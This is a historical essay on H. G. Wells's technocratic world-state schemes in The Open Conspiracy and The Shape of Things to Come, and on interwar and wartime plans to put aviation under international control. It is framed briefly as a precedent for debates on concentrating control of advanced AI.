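# H. G. Wells's technocratic world state as a precedent for centralized control

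## The Open Conspiracy: a world government built by persuasion

H. G. Wells (1866–1946) was an English novelist and political writer, now known mainly for scientific romances such as *The Time Machine* (1895) and *The War of the Worlds* (1898). For some forty years he also argued that a single world state should replace sovereign nations. Between the world wars he described two ways in which people with technical skill might bring this about. In *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), they persuade the public; in the novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), airmen take over air transport after civilization has collapsed. Both books describe technocracy in detail, a system in which people rule because of their technical or scientific skill rather than because they were elected. The books are relevant again because some people now argue that advanced AI should answer to one authority or to a small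 group of experts.

Wells called for a world state in *Anticipations* (1901), and in *A Modern Utopia* (1905) he gave it a voluntary ruling order, the "samurai". He was a socialist, though *H.G. Wells and the New Liberalism* (Toye, 2008) argues that scholars have stressed his socialism at the expense of his commitment to liberalism. His novel *The World Set Free* (1914) contains an early form of his later argument. In the novel, scientists release the energy of the atom, nations destroy one another's cities with atomic bombs, and the surviving rulers meet at Brissago in Switzerland and set up a world government. The new weapon has made independent nations too dangerous to keep, but their rulers accept this only after the catastrophe. By 1928 Wells wanted to establish a world government without a catastrophe first.

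### Why peace needed world control

Wells thought that disarmament alone could not end war. He argued that states fight over markets and raw materials and because growing populations press on one another, so a league of nations that ignored those pressures would leave the causes of war in place. He concluded that world control had to cover arms, the production and movement of staple goods, credit, transport, and the growth and migration of population.

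Wells's economic program is far-reaching socialism, but not total. No company or nation could hold back raw materials that others needed. A central world authority would maintain the currency, and a world banking organization would manage credit. Farmers would become secure tenants, householders would arrange their houses and gardens as they liked, and outside the controlled fields people could use their abilities as they wished. His plan for population is more troubling. Wells made collective control of population "a primary condition" of the world community, and expected to achieve it through contraception and small economic inducements. The community's directors could use the inducements to raise or lower the general birth rate, or "the birthrate of specific types", as they saw fit. Wells gives that power only half a sentence, and elsewhere in the book he describes the people of India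 and other colonies as "low-grade population".

Wells uses a parable to argue that one movement must take on all of this together. Three shipwrecked sailors each want a different cut of the only pig on the island, and nobody eats because each goes after his own piece. Only the cabin boy proposes catching the whole pig. Wells admits that he tells the story because he finds the case for piecemeal reform too tedious to argue against. The link between economic rivalry and war was plausible in 1928, but it does not show that a single body must manage everything.

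### From movement to directorate

Wells expected a minority within every useful occupation to do this work. He rejected Marx's class war because he thought deprived people were likelier to lash out than to build, and he had no more faith in "the indiscriminating rule of universal democracy". In banking, his worked example, some bankers extort, many follow routine, and a few are curious about what banking does and how it might work better. Those few belong in the Open Conspiracy, his name for a public, loosely organized movement, along with their counterparts among engineers, manufacturers, farmers and organizers of transport. Wells valued scientists above all but did not want them to rule. He compared them to "a swarm of marvellous bees", specialists with stings, whom people of broader intelligence must house and protect.

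The movement starts with friends, students or colleagues who meet weekly and study history, biology and economics. Their groups stay separate but set up special-purpose societies to fund laboratories, index research, found schools or investigate money and industry. In each country a political group organizes the members as a voting bloc and gets the existing administration to cooperate. As the societies direct more and more of science, business and education, they gain the experience and personnel of a government. Wells says the movement should itself become the world directorate, the expert body that would manage the world's shared affairs, rather than create one and then step aside. His precedent was the Soviet Communist Party, "a propagandist association becoming a commonweal", although he thought its doctrine stale.

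Groups could otherwise go their own way, provided that they accepted six requirements:

1. Existing governments, and everyone's acceptance of them, are provisional.
2. Members do all they can to reduce the conflicts of those governments, their military use of people and property, and their interference with a world economic system.
3. A responsible world directorate replaces private, local or national ownership of at least credit, transport and staple production.
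4. The world needs biological controls, for example of population and disease.
5. Everyone should have a minimum standard of freedom and welfare.
6. Members put the creation of the directorate, and the growth of human knowledge and power, before their personal lives, and accept that immortality lies in the race and not in the individual.

Wells later called the first edition "an unsatisfactory little book" and published revisions in 1930 and 1931 and a final version in 1933. By then the six requirements had become seven, but only because the remark about immortality was now listed separately, and Wells conceded that it might be unnecessary. His views on organization changed more. In 1928 he had warned against merging the groups too early. In the later text he cites "the dreadful examples of Christianity and Communism" and tells readers to give up any idea that the Open Conspiracy could ever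 become a single organization. This is hard to reconcile with the third requirement, which he kept, because scattered groups cannot own the world's credit and transport without creating some body to do so.

Many readers still wanted an organization. Lesley Hall's *Open Conspirators Seek Similar* draws on the letters they sent to Wells asking where to enroll. Some founded their own groups, including the Hornsey Open Conspiracy Group in 1928. A larger body, the Federation of Progressive Societies and Individuals, followed in 1932 and had its own World Airways Committee. Wells refused to lead them, and Hall finds it almost impossible to trace any direct results. The discussion groups did appear much as Wells had predicted, but nothing in Hall's account suggests that any of them began to acquire the functions of a government, as his whole plan required.

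### Directions that people obey like a map

Wells placed "a bureau of information and advice" at the center of the world economy. It would survey the planet's resources, estimate needs, apportion production and control distribution. He saw its beginnings in geological surveys, government statistics and the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, which reviewed world harvests and needs. He compared the bureau's directions to a map, which "imposes no will on anyone" but which people obey anyway. He expected people to follow the directions without being commanded to, because the directions would be accurate and education would have taught everyone to want them followed.

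The comparison with a map leaves out the hard part of governing, which is choosing the destination. A bureau that apportions production must decide whether scarce steel goes to one region's railways or another's hospitals, and how much comfort people should give up now for research. Better statistics narrow such disputes but do not end them. A region that distrusts the bureau also can't ignore it as a traveler can ignore a map, because the region depends on the bureau for coal.

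Wells had a stronger example in the international Postal Union, which could get a registered letter from Chile to Norway without a world sovereign. He noted that it worked and that people criticized it "without awe or malice". But governments joined the union by treaty, and every country gains when letters arrive, whereas sharing out raw materials produces losers. Wells also used the parable of the pig to warn reformers not to settle for single-purpose arrangements like the union.

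Wells called a world parliament "an inconceivable instrument of government" because people speak so many languages. The later edition also rules out "any sort of council that meets and talks". World government would work as science does, through published statements and criticism. Wells also allows there that there may be "systems of world control rather than a single world state", with the officials who protect health only loosely connected to those who run communications. This is a real retreat from the 1928 picture, and it brings him closer to the Postal Union. He doesn't settle in either edition whether the controlling bodies would be elected or would draw their authority "from other sanctions", though in 1928 he hoped to be more precise before the end of the book.

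### Where persuasion stops

The movement's first major public act would probably be to refuse war service. Members would declare in peacetime that they would not fight in any war, or would fight only after the dispute had gone fully and fairly to arbitration. Wells thought people who kept silent until war broke out had little right to object afterward.

The pledge applied only to wars between nations. Members could still train as soldiers and fight for the world commonweal, another of Wells's names for the world state. The movement would persuade whenever it could, but "where it is not allowed to illuminate and persuade it must fight". Wells listed the countries that could impose disarmament on everyone else if they agreed among themselves: the English-speaking states, France, Germany, Holland, Switzerland, the Scandinavian countries and Russia. He called waiting for the whole world to consent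 "fantastic pedantry". Most of the world's people lived outside those countries, so the government he hoped to build by persuasion might well have reached them by force.

### The safeguard of openness

Wells warned that a conspiracy that merely seized governments and held on to world power might be "the exact reverse of success", and he thought a "world Cæsar" hardly better than chaos. Because "Man is an imperfect animal and never quite trustworthy in the dark", he argued that the movement must renounce secrecy and tactical dishonesty and take every step in public, even if this slowed or weakened it. Publicity makes people behave better and lets outsiders catch mistakes that the experts miss.

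Wells's plan gives critics no means of removing a directorate that continues a ruinous policy after they have exposed it. He wanted criticism "powerful enough to modify or supersede" whatever was failing, but also "restrained from making spasmodic interruptions", and he does not say who would restrain it. He provides no parliament that could dismiss the directorate's experts and promises no election. Other states could not intervene, because the directorate would have absorbed them and become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The critics would also depend on the directorate for credit and transport.

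A defender of Wells could point to the guaranteed minimum of freedom, the variety of independent groups, and an upbringing that teaches officials to accept correction as good scientists do. These safeguards work only while officials are willing to listen, and Wells himself said that people are not safe from lapses in that willingness.

Wells's account of Russia makes the difficulty worse. He wrote that the Soviet party had come to power under an "urgent militant necessity for mental unanimity" and had repressed criticism as a result. He expected the Open Conspiracy to provoke fierce resistance too, once it began to take over education and business. It would then face the same pressure to silence its critics, just as it was becoming a government.

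### "Liberal fascism"

In the summer of 1932 Wells called for a more disciplined organization than a network of study groups. Speaking at the Liberal Summer School in Oxford, he proposed "Liberal Fascisti", a vanguard that would replace slow parliamentary democracy much as Mussolini's party had replaced it in Italy. Time magazine described his proposal as "a sort of diluted British Fascism" and reported that it shocked the audience. The Spectator (1932), reviewing the book in which he printed the address, found in it a return to his early belief that reason was not enough and that someone had to reach the will directly. On this view, Liberals should study Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, to learn how a devoted order works.

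Eight years earlier, in a 1924 essay, Wells had condemned both Moscow and Rome for embodying "the rule of a minority conceited enough" to think it understood human life and could terrorize its critics into happiness. The blogger Charles Crawford reproduces part of the essay in *h g wells liberal fascist enlightened nazi* (2009). The Marxist writer Christopher Caudwell, in *H.G. Wells, A Study in Utopianism*, counted "Liberal Fascism" among a series of remedies that Wells adopted and then abandoned. But the idea had roots in the 1928 book, where Wells suggested that young people form groups "not unlike those of the Bohemian Sokols or the Italian Fasci". (The Sokols were Czech gymnastic societies.) The matching passage in the later edition omits the comparison.

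Historians disagree about how important the phrase is. Philip Coupland used it as the title of a 2000 essay. According to John Partington's summary of the argument in a *Book Review* (2005), Wells rejected the fascism of his day but invented his own totalitarian elites to bring about a liberal world order: the samurai, the airmen of the 1933 novel and the "Purple Shirts" of *The Holy Terror* (1939). Some of Wells's methods paralleled those of Mussolini and, to a lesser extent, the British fascist leader Oswald Mosley.

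Partington himself calls the critic Harold Bloom's description of Wells as a "burgeoning Fascist" extreme and unfair. He had subtitled an earlier article, *H.G. Wells and the World State* (Partington, 2003), "A Liberal Cosmopolitan in a Totalitarian Age". A cosmopolitan's first loyalty is to humanity, not to a nation. The 1928 book supports that description. Wells despised flags, armies and the worship of leaders, and wanted world unity for the sake of free thought and experiment.

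Partington's phrase describes the world Wells hoped to reach, while Coupland's describes the people who were to lead the way to it. Coupland's matters more for judging the scheme as a form of government, because Wells meant the movement to become the directorate. Members who had learned to obey while the movement was seeking power would keep that habit in office, where criticism was to be the only check on them.

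## How the airmen take, use and lose power in The Shape of Things to Come

The plot of Wells's 1933 novel depends on a catastrophe, which he had hoped in 1928 to do without. *The Shape of Things to Come* takes the form of a school history written in 2106. Philip Raven, a League of Nations official, reads the book in his dreams and writes down what he remembers, and Wells appears as the friend who edits the notes after Raven's death. In this history, the slump of the 1930s ruins the old states' finances, and a war from 1940 to 1950 destroys most of what remains. A plague then kills half the world's population, according to the blog Raritania (2013). Survivors of the "Famished Fifties" struggle to grow food on their own plots, and most governments can no longer pay their diplomats.

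### Basra, 1965

The surviving aeroplane and shipping operators have formed a Transport Union for mutual protection. In 1965 it calls a conference at Basra, in Iraq, attended by engineers, doctors, teachers and young lawyers whose average age is about thirty-three. The official subject is "Scientific and Mercantile Communications and Associated Questions". The organizers keep their language dull to avoid provoking what is left of the old governments. The technicians tell no outright lies, but they hide the scale of what they are doing, and so give up the openness that *The Open Conspiracy* relied on.

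The airmen set up the Air and Sea Control, which takes over every existing aerodrome, beacon and landing light. "There was no question of purchase", Wells writes. The owner of every aeroplane in the world must register it, charge the common tariff and pay the Control a fee. The Control treats anyone who refuses as a pirate. It denies pirates landing grounds and fuel, and its police may drive them out of the air. It also boycotts any region that shelters them, which gives the people there a reason to turn pirates away.

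The main opposition comes from Peshkoff, a Soviet commissar, who insists that Moscow will never let the Control's machines cross its territory. He warns Ivan Englehart, a Russian aviator who supports the plan, to wait until he gets home. Englehart reminds Peshkoff that he flew to Basra in Englehart's squadron, and asks how he means to return. Peshkoff sits down in dismay. The Soviet state backs him, but he can't get home without the airmen. Their air transport is a chokepoint, a service that others depend on, so whoever controls it can make them comply.

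The Control's first police force has about 3,000 aeroplanes, a hundred patrol ships and 25,000 men. Any great power of the 1930s could have fielded that many men, but by 1965 no government has a comparable force.

### From transport to trade, money and schools

The operators' paper money, the "air-dollar", is already circulating when the conference meets. Wells defines one air-dollar as the price of carrying a cubic metre of goods weighing ten kilograms for two hundred kilometres at a hundred kilometres an hour. People accept it because the only alternatives are makeshift regional currencies. Its value depends on the aeroplanes continuing to fly, so anyone who saves air-dollars has an interest in the Control's survival. Wells calls it a unit of energy, although the fuel needed for a journey would vary with the aircraft. The experts at Basra already plan to replace it with an "energy dollar"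 in which the Control can pay wages and price everything it sells.

The Control extends its power to production by buying goods. A farmer who has been feeding only his family has no reason to grow cotton unless someone will carry it away and pay for it, and the Control does both. By 1970 it has as many as 25,000 aeroplanes in the air at once. It also builds steel cargo ships, runs power stations and works oil wells. Two offshoots, the Supply Control and the Food Control, deal in metals, clothing, chemicals and food. By 1975 Wells credits the organization with "a practical ownership of the trade in staple products throughout the world", yet its own output is at most an eighth of what it buys from outside producers and resells. Those producers have no other way to reach a distant market, so the Control doesn't need to own their farms and factories.

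The Control puts its surplus into expansion, including schools. In 1975 the schools have between seven and eight million pupils, who learn science, world history and the aims of the Modern State, the book's name for the world state. The organization also controls most new supplies of paper and the reviving telegraph and telephone systems, which makes it hard for a rival to publish anything.

All this property belongs to the Modern State Society. Its members, called Fellows, must meet a standard of technical competence and accept the Society's discipline. They vote on local questions and choose delegates to a central council. The Society thus admits its own electorate, which numbers about a quarter of a million in 1970 and just over a million in 1975. Rejected candidates become some of the Society's most energetic enemies.

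Wells shows convincingly how the recovery threatens the airmen's power. Once the Control starts buying, moneylenders, landlords and middlemen come back to organize other people's labor for profit. Debt serfdom returns, as does convict labor that the Control's inspectors can hardly distinguish from kidnapping. Old governments revive and demand tolls. The Fascist government in Rome puts a customs barrier across the road at Ventimiglia and stops the Control's lorries. "These things are returning about as fast as we are growing", the Supply Control reports in 1976. The chokepoint gave the airmen power over an exhausted world, but the recovery they brought about has given other people the means to resist them.

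### "The only sovereign upon this planet"

When the Fellows meet again at Basra in 1978, the reviving governments send missions to bring the Controls under law. The hosts limit bookings to keep down the crowd, restrict the visitors' use of telephones and radio, and give them nowhere to meet. The British representative wants to lodge a protest but can't find out where. Wells plays the scene for comedy, but the problem is serious, because the Control has the powers of a government and the representative can find no minister, court or parliament that answers for it.

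In a closed meeting, the Fellow William Ryan says that they can "treat with 'em, bribe 'em, or rule 'em". Shi-lung-tang argues for treaties and bribes. M. L. Tagore, a botanist, thinks the Society should go on organizing and persuading but must never use force. Wells had preferred a similar method in 1928, but in the novel the social psychologists harshly criticize Tagore's speech. Arden Essenden, whom Wells calls "the fanatic of action", wins the meeting over by arguing that people who hold power and fail to use it fully are traitors to humanity.

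The conference expands the police to a million men and appoints a World Council, which announces by radio and in print that it is "the only sovereign upon this planet" and that property rights which do not serve the general welfare no longer exist. In practice, the Council is gentler with small owners. Its Life-time Plan lets most existing farmers and traders carry on until they retire or die, but allows no independent ones under the age of twenty in 1980, under thirty in 1990 or under forty in 2000. Wells presents this gradual approach as a lesson learned from the haste and suffering of Stalin's first Five Year Plan.

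The Council is less patient with its armed opponents. Rome's Fascists seize an aeroplane factory at Turin and an aerodrome at Ostia, and the air police respond with Pacificin, a gas that knocks people out for about thirty-six hours. At Ostia, the police commander there, Luigi Roselli, finds the Pope blessing three new aeroplanes in front of the Italian king. Roselli has orders to use gas only against armed resistance. He hates the Church and drops it anyway, and a falling container kills a young priest.

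According to the novel, the Council could have apologized. Instead, ten days later, its guards close the chief holy places of Mecca. The Council also shuts kosher slaughterhouses throughout the world, suppresses some religious observances in India and imposes an Act of Uniformity under which there is to be "one faith only in the world". One officer's disobedience has led to a worldwide campaign against religion, which nobody outside the Council has the authority to stop.

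### The Tyranny of the Second Council

The first Council's members are overworked, and they turn to love affairs, favorites and private collections. Essenden's wife accuses him of joining a reactionary plot, and he is executed, although the historian of 2106 finds no real evidence against him. Younger people with stricter teachers replace the founders one at a time by outworking them, without an election or a coup. By 2017 three colleges have trained more than a third of the Council.

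This second Council, which historians in the novel call the Air Dictatorship or the Puritan Tyranny, rules for nearly forty years. It withdraws the old literature, jails people for "hate incitement" and keeps everyone busy, inventing work if necessary. After 2020 there is no record of any schools except its own. Between 2000 and 2040 it also replaces or disinfects every dwelling on earth, and cholera, typhus, measles and influenza disappear.

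The historian concludes that "the good was beyond all measure greater than the evil". This verdict is suspect because it comes from a textbook written for the school system that the Tyranny made universal. The bias is plainest in the passage on the Jews, where the historian insists that they suffered no "specific persecution" under the Tyranny and that education rid them of "their oddity and racial egotism" in little more than three generations. Yet the world government had banned their food and closed every school where they might have taught their children differently. Wells published this in the year Hitler took power, and nothing in the passage suggests that he meant it ironically.

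Wells does keep some distance from his historian's views elsewhere. As Raven's editor, he remarks that posterity's leniency toward Mussolini, Stalin and Hitler clashes with his own "profoundly liberal and Anglo-Saxon prejudices". He also quotes the notebooks of an artist, Ariston Theotocopulos, who complains about the Council's ugly buildings and writes that "the core of life is wilfulness". Wells could see what was wrong with the Tyranny, but his historian still maintains that there was no other way.

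### Why the Council steps down

The Council loses power to its own staff. It has put education and law under a Department of General Psychology, whose researchers study how people live and work together. They train officials to expect reasons for what they do, and those officials eventually return the Council's instructions as "insufficient" or unsuited to the workers concerned. When the Council demands obedience, the Education Control replies with a treatise on "the social harmfulness of unquestioning obedience". Meanwhile the Controls arrange their joint work directly with one another and increasingly ignore the Council.

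The final dispute begins when the education officials lift a thirty-year-old ban on competing naked in athletics, and the Council decides to make this a test of its authority. At a conference at Mégève in 2059, the officials' spokesman, Emil Donadieu, tells the Council that the world no longer needs to be governed. War and poverty are over, he says, and the Controls can look after food, housing and transport by themselves. Eric Gunnarsson, the youngest and most ambitious councillor, starts to object and receives a lecture on the history of government. The Declaration of Mégève then thanks the "Heroic Council" and announces that the world state has followed the nations it absorbed "to extinction".

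Wells explains part of this convincingly. The Council can't run farms, hospitals and power stations without trained people, and those people can refuse to work. This gives them much the same leverage over the Council that the pilots once had over Peshkoff. But the conference of 1978 had authorized a million police, and Wells doesn't say whose orders they would take in 2059, or why men who had jailed their critics for decades don't call on them. He assumes that the councillors, who are old and have won completely, would give up power. He makes this easier to accept by supposing that two generations of schooling have left almost nobody who wants to rule.

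Unelected power does not disappear with the Council. The Controls remain in charge of the world's transport, food and housing. The historian mentions in passing that the Department of General Psychology still directs education and law in 2106. If the department went wrong, there would be no rival school system to train people who might notice.

### The 1936 film

Many people know the story from *Things to Come*, the film Alexander Korda produced from Wells's screenplay. The name Wings Over the World comes from the film, not the book. In the film, an airman named John Cabal lands in the ruins of Everytown, a city ruled by a warlord, who takes him prisoner. Cabal's colleagues arrive in enormous aircraft, drop sleeping gas and take over.

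The film leaves out the decade of buying, banking and teaching, so the airmen appear to win because they have better machines. It also leaves out Mégève, and ends in 2036 with a governing council still in charge. The council fires a gun to send two people around the moon while a crowd tries to stop the launch. The crowd's leader is Theotocopulos, who in the book only grumbles in his notebooks and helps decorate the conference site.

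### What the takeover needs

The book's version depends on four assumptions:

1. No rival is strong enough to resist. War, plague and bankruptcy have disarmed the governments, and the Control's many opponents never combine.
2. Technicians are loyal to one another before their countries or employers. Russian airmen side with Basra against Moscow, and the Control counts on skilled workers in mines and power stations that it doesn't yet own.
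3. The rulers have no personal ambitions that interfere with their work.
4. The rulers leave when the work is finished, although there is no established way to remove them.

Wells himself shows how easily the third can fail. The founders give in to vanity and favoritism, and the stricter training he offers as a remedy produces rulers who want no luxuries but can't give up power.

George Orwell attacked the first two in his 1941 essay *Wells, Hitler and the World State*, a response to newspaper articles in which Wells had called German air power "largely spent" and proposed federal world control of the air. *Orwell's row with Wells* (Kultura Press, 2023) recounts that the essay appeared in the magazine *Horizon* shortly before Wells was due for dinner at Orwell's flat, where the two men quarreled.

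Orwell accepted that a world state was desirable but asked how anyone could achieve it, since none of the five great military powers would consider submitting to one. He thought Wells had put science, order and aeroplanes on one side and nationalism, religion and war on the other. Nazi Germany combined the two, with its planning, steel and state-supported research "all in the service of ideas appropriate to the Stone Age". Orwell argued that people would fight for race, leader or homeland, but that hardly anyone would shed blood for Wells's reasonable view of the world.

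This most weakens the assumption about technicians. Wells expected people of "the salaried type of mind", who cared more about the work than about profit, to find national loyalties absurd, but salaried German engineers and pilots built and flew Hitler's bombers. Orwell also compared the early Bolsheviks to the Puritan "Rule of the Saints", which he called a military despotism with witchcraft trials. Eight years earlier, Wells had called his own second Council "this rule of the new saints", and meant it largely as praise.

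Wells still has a good reply to this criticism. In the novel, the great powers never agree to share control of the air. The historian calls a real French proposal for an international airline and a League air force "plainly Utopian and impracticable" while sovereign states survived. The airmen succeed only after those states have used science to destroy one another. The blog Airminded finds the same sequence in several of Wells's works, where technology first wrecks an irrational society and then makes a rational one possible. Wells also doesn't treat nationalism and religion as weak in this book. In 2000, more than twenty years after the Council proclaims itself sovereign, nineteen-twentieths of humanity remain outside its organization. Orwell granted that a planned society run by scientists would probably prevail "sooner or later", but he denied that it was close.

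The reply works only if a war ruins every side about equally. The Second World War, during which Orwell was writing, left the United States and the Soviet Union with far larger air forces than before. Even after equal ruin, the surviving pilots would have to join the airmen at Basra rather than the nearest government that could feed them. In the novel, some do not. The Fascists in Rome have their own airmen, whom the Control has refused to license. They lose because there are too few of them, and Wells gives little reason why there were not more.

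## The real plans to put aviation under international control

In 1932, the year before Wells published his account of the Basra conference, diplomats in Geneva debated whether governments should hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations. Between 1920 and 1950, British and American campaigners made many proposals for international control, first of aviation and then of atomic energy. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi asks why people who greatly feared these technologies wanted to use them to keep the peace instead of banning them.

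Zaidi's answer is a set of beliefs he calls technological internationalism. Its supporters thought that modern machines both required international government and made it possible. They expected airliners to bind countries together through trade and an international air force to punish aggressors. They were mostly liberals, but they put great faith in advanced weapons and described bombing under international authority as police work. They also expected technical experts to run the new bodies, and Zaidi names Wells among the intellectuals who called for this. Zaidi uses archives, official British, American and League papers, and campaign pamphlets to trace the atomic plans of 1946 back to the earlier plans for aviation. Historians have usually treated the atomic plans as the work of scientists reacting to the bomb.

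### Airliners that could become bombers

Many people in Britain between the wars expected a "knock-out blow", a surprise air attack that would wreck a country's cities and force it to surrender within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) attributes the popularity of the idea of an international air force to this theory combined with an older liberal faith in international law. Stanley Baldwin, a former Conservative prime minister, gave the theory its slogan in November 1932 when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favorably but without much hope of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

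Baldwin mentioned civil aviation because abolishing air forces would not have been enough. A country that gave up its air force but kept a big airline could still arm its airliners and use them as makeshift bombers, so its neighbors would refuse to disarm.

In February, the French Delegation (1932) proposed to the Geneva disarmament conference that only an international air service under the League of Nations be allowed to build or use large airliners. The League would have a permanent right to requisition them. National air forces could keep their light aircraft, but they could keep medium ones only if their governments promised to lend them to the League against an aggressor. They would give up their heaviest bombers to a League air force. The French left the weight limits blank for experts to fill in. A country bombed in breach of the rules could immediately use all its own aircraft, as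 long as it notified the League. Nothing would take effect until every party had ratified the agreement.

In April the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) explained how the airlines would work. International Air Transport Unions, each covering a large part of the globe, would own the big aircraft or transfer them to international operating companies. Each government would buy the aircraft from their owners and contribute them to its union, which would divide orders for new ones among the members' factories. An assembly of member states would make the final decisions on routes, and governments would keep their airfields. The French maintained that the scheme did not affect "the essential sovereign rights of States". This was optimistic, since a government that joined would lose its large airliners and promise not to seize them, even in wartime.

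Other delegations were suspicious of French motives. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported that the Germans could find no disarmament in the plan, and that the Italians joked that France, facing 57 armed states, proposed to create a 58th. According to *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, documents in the French Foreign Ministry's archives support the charge that the plan's authors "did not mean to disarm at all".

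France tried again in November with a plan for Europe, set out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932). A European Air Transport Union would manage public air transport. National air forces would give up their bombers, which could go to a permanent League force of volunteers recruited under national quotas. A majority vote of the League's Council would be enough to order help for a victim of aggression, so no single government could block it. In February 1933 Britain proposed to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the news report *Regulation of Aviation*. The United States had less to fear from bombers than France or Britain did, and so less reason to accept limits on its airlines. The conference ended in 1934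 without an agreement, after Germany and Japan had announced that they were leaving the League.

### Designing a police force that nobody could capture

The most persistent British campaigner was David Davies, a wealthy Welsh philanthropist and former Liberal MP who became Lord Davies in 1932 and founded the New Commonwealth Society that year. Its founding statement in The Spectator (1932) called first for an international magistracy that could reconsider treaties, and only then for an international force to uphold the law. Without the magistracy, the force would have had to defend every existing border, however unjust.

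*Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century* (Lawry, 2022) describes the design Davies published in 1930. A tribunal of statesmen, lawyers and technical experts would rule on disputed borders. An executive committee, with permanent seats for the great powers, would command the police through a "high constable". National forces would keep order at home but would be too weak to attack a neighbor. Davies put the headquarters and arsenal in Palestine, which he thought easy to defend. Lawry considers this location potentially disastrous, given the political violence there, and notes that the scheme relied on states accepting the tribunal's judgments without reservation.

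Davies thought in 1930 that an international police force could not yet rely on aircraft alone, and he wanted an army and navy as well. But Holman shows that his society's publications dealt almost entirely with the air force. The idea appealed well beyond the Liberals. Winston Churchill became president of the society's British section in 1936, and Labour's 1935 manifesto promised to propose an international air police.

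Philip Noel Baker, a Labour politician and former professor of international relations, tried in 1934 to work out how to stop a great power from taking over an international air force. Its chief of staff would come from a smaller country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, and its bases would be in smaller countries too, so that no powerful government could seize the aircraft. The League would recruit the airmen from all over Europe and pay them well. Noel Baker estimated that a thousand aircraft would be enough at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their own air forces.

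He wanted the force to have only fighters, since it would face nothing worse than converted airliners once national air forces were gone. But if an aggressor ignored every warning and kept bombing cities, he expected the League to respond as a last resort by arming other countries' airliners and bombing the aggressor's cities, even though international control was meant to prevent civil aircraft from being used this way.

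The journalist Jonathan Griffin put more trust in ownership. He was secretary of a committee that designed World Airways, a corporation that would own all the world's aircraft and aerodromes and take no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Post offices would sell its shares to the public. The corporation could not insure its property against war, so small investors everywhere would lose money if war broke out, even far away. A two-thirds majority of the member governments not at war could send the aircraft against an aggressor.

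Critics on the left doubted that the police would be benevolent. The communist journalist Tom Wintringham said that only people in comfortable suburbs saw policemen that way. H. N. Brailsford, a socialist, feared that the League would use an air force to create "a stifling international despotism". The pacifist Helena Swanwick objected that a country that expected the League to rule against it might attack before the force could act.

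J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, and that Europe would have to become a federation before it could have a common air force. Events supported him, and by 1937 Germany and Italy clearly would not join such a force. L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore, concluded that it would need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force. At that size it would in effect have been a military alliance against Germany and Italy. Soon after the Munich agreement of 1938, Charlton called for faster British rearmament.

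### Pride, trade and empire

Zaidi argues that the British proposals reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and pride in British air power and science, as well as fear of bombing. A country that led the world in aviation could expect a leading part in any international force. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of Zaidi's book and two others, that many early plans for a global force relied on particular countries' armed services, often the planner's own, flying an international flag.

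The plans also drew partly on imperial practice. The Royal Air Force was already using aircraft to control people in Iraq and in Waziristan, on the northwestern frontier of British India. Zaidi argues that internationalists hoped to apply in Europe what imperial governments had learned from this. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall wrote that an international air force would protect civilization from "barbaric hordes". In 1934 Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, suggested that the international force could take over the work of "preserving order in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation".

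Under Attlee's suggestion, villagers in Waziristan would still have faced bombers, but under a different flag. The plans depended on the consent of governments, and colonial peoples had little or no say in what those governments agreed to.

### With permission and without it

Wells's airmen and the real planners both wanted an organization with a near-monopoly of large aircraft, a staff whose loyalty was international, and the power to keep offenders out of the air. They differed over who would authorize it. In the French plan, governments would ratify a treaty, buy out the airlines' owners, keep their own airfields and vote on how the unions ran, whereas Wells's technicians ask nobody's permission. Davies also barred his police from interfering in member states' domestic affairs, a limit that Wells's World Council ignores.

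The planners included safeguards that Wells left out. Governments could outvote the experts, and quotas and small-country bases would make it harder for one nation to take control of the force. But any great power could defeat the plan by refusing to join, a problem Wells avoided only by having a war destroy the great powers first.

Wells knew the real proposals well and evidently thought the idea worth campaigning for. His fictional historian dismisses the French scheme and adds that it seems insincere. A small group under Pierre Denis had drawn up that scheme, which came from *Essential News*, a London periodical that Griffin edited. Yet Wells himself belonged to the Next Five Years Group, which in 1935 urged the British government to consider an international air force to prevent the misuse of civil aircraft. In 1940, as Holman records, he called for governments to entrust control of the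 air to "a fully-empowered world-directorate".

### Chicago, Dumbarton Oaks and the UN Charter

The Second World War revived both halves of the idea. Zaidi describes American campaigners such as the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace and Ely Culbertson, a celebrated bridge player who published a plan for a world federation in 1943. In 1944, members of the American Society of International Law discussed an air force that an international council could use immediately against an aggressor. Early in 1945, Donald Bennett, who had commanded the RAF's pathfinder squadrons, published a detailed plan for an "International Law Force" that gave aircraft no special emphasis. The war had shown that bombing alone did not bring victory, which weakened the case for policing the world entirely from the air.

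Officials from the great powers planned the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in late summer and autumn 1944. The Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international air force, according to Chesterman, but the negotiators settled on national contingents that the Security Council could call on. Article 43 of the UN Charter committed members to negotiate the details "as soon as possible", and Article 45 required them to keep national air units ready for urgent action.

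No government has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Military Staff Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members, reported in 1948 that it could not complete the task it was given two years earlier. The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equal forces, while the others wanted each to contribute what it was best equipped to provide. Even if they had agreed, the resulting force could have policed small countries but not the powers most capable of starting another world war, because each permanent member could veto action against itself.

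At the Chicago conference on civil aviation in November 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would own the aircraft on the main international routes. *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), an editorial in New Zealand's Southland Times, called the proposal idealistic and pointed out that both countries were weak in air power and had much to gain from central control. Lord Swinton, for Britain, argued for a strong international authority on security grounds. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944) reported his warning that a country with a large fleet of transport planes could land troops by air, as Germany had done in Holland in 1940.

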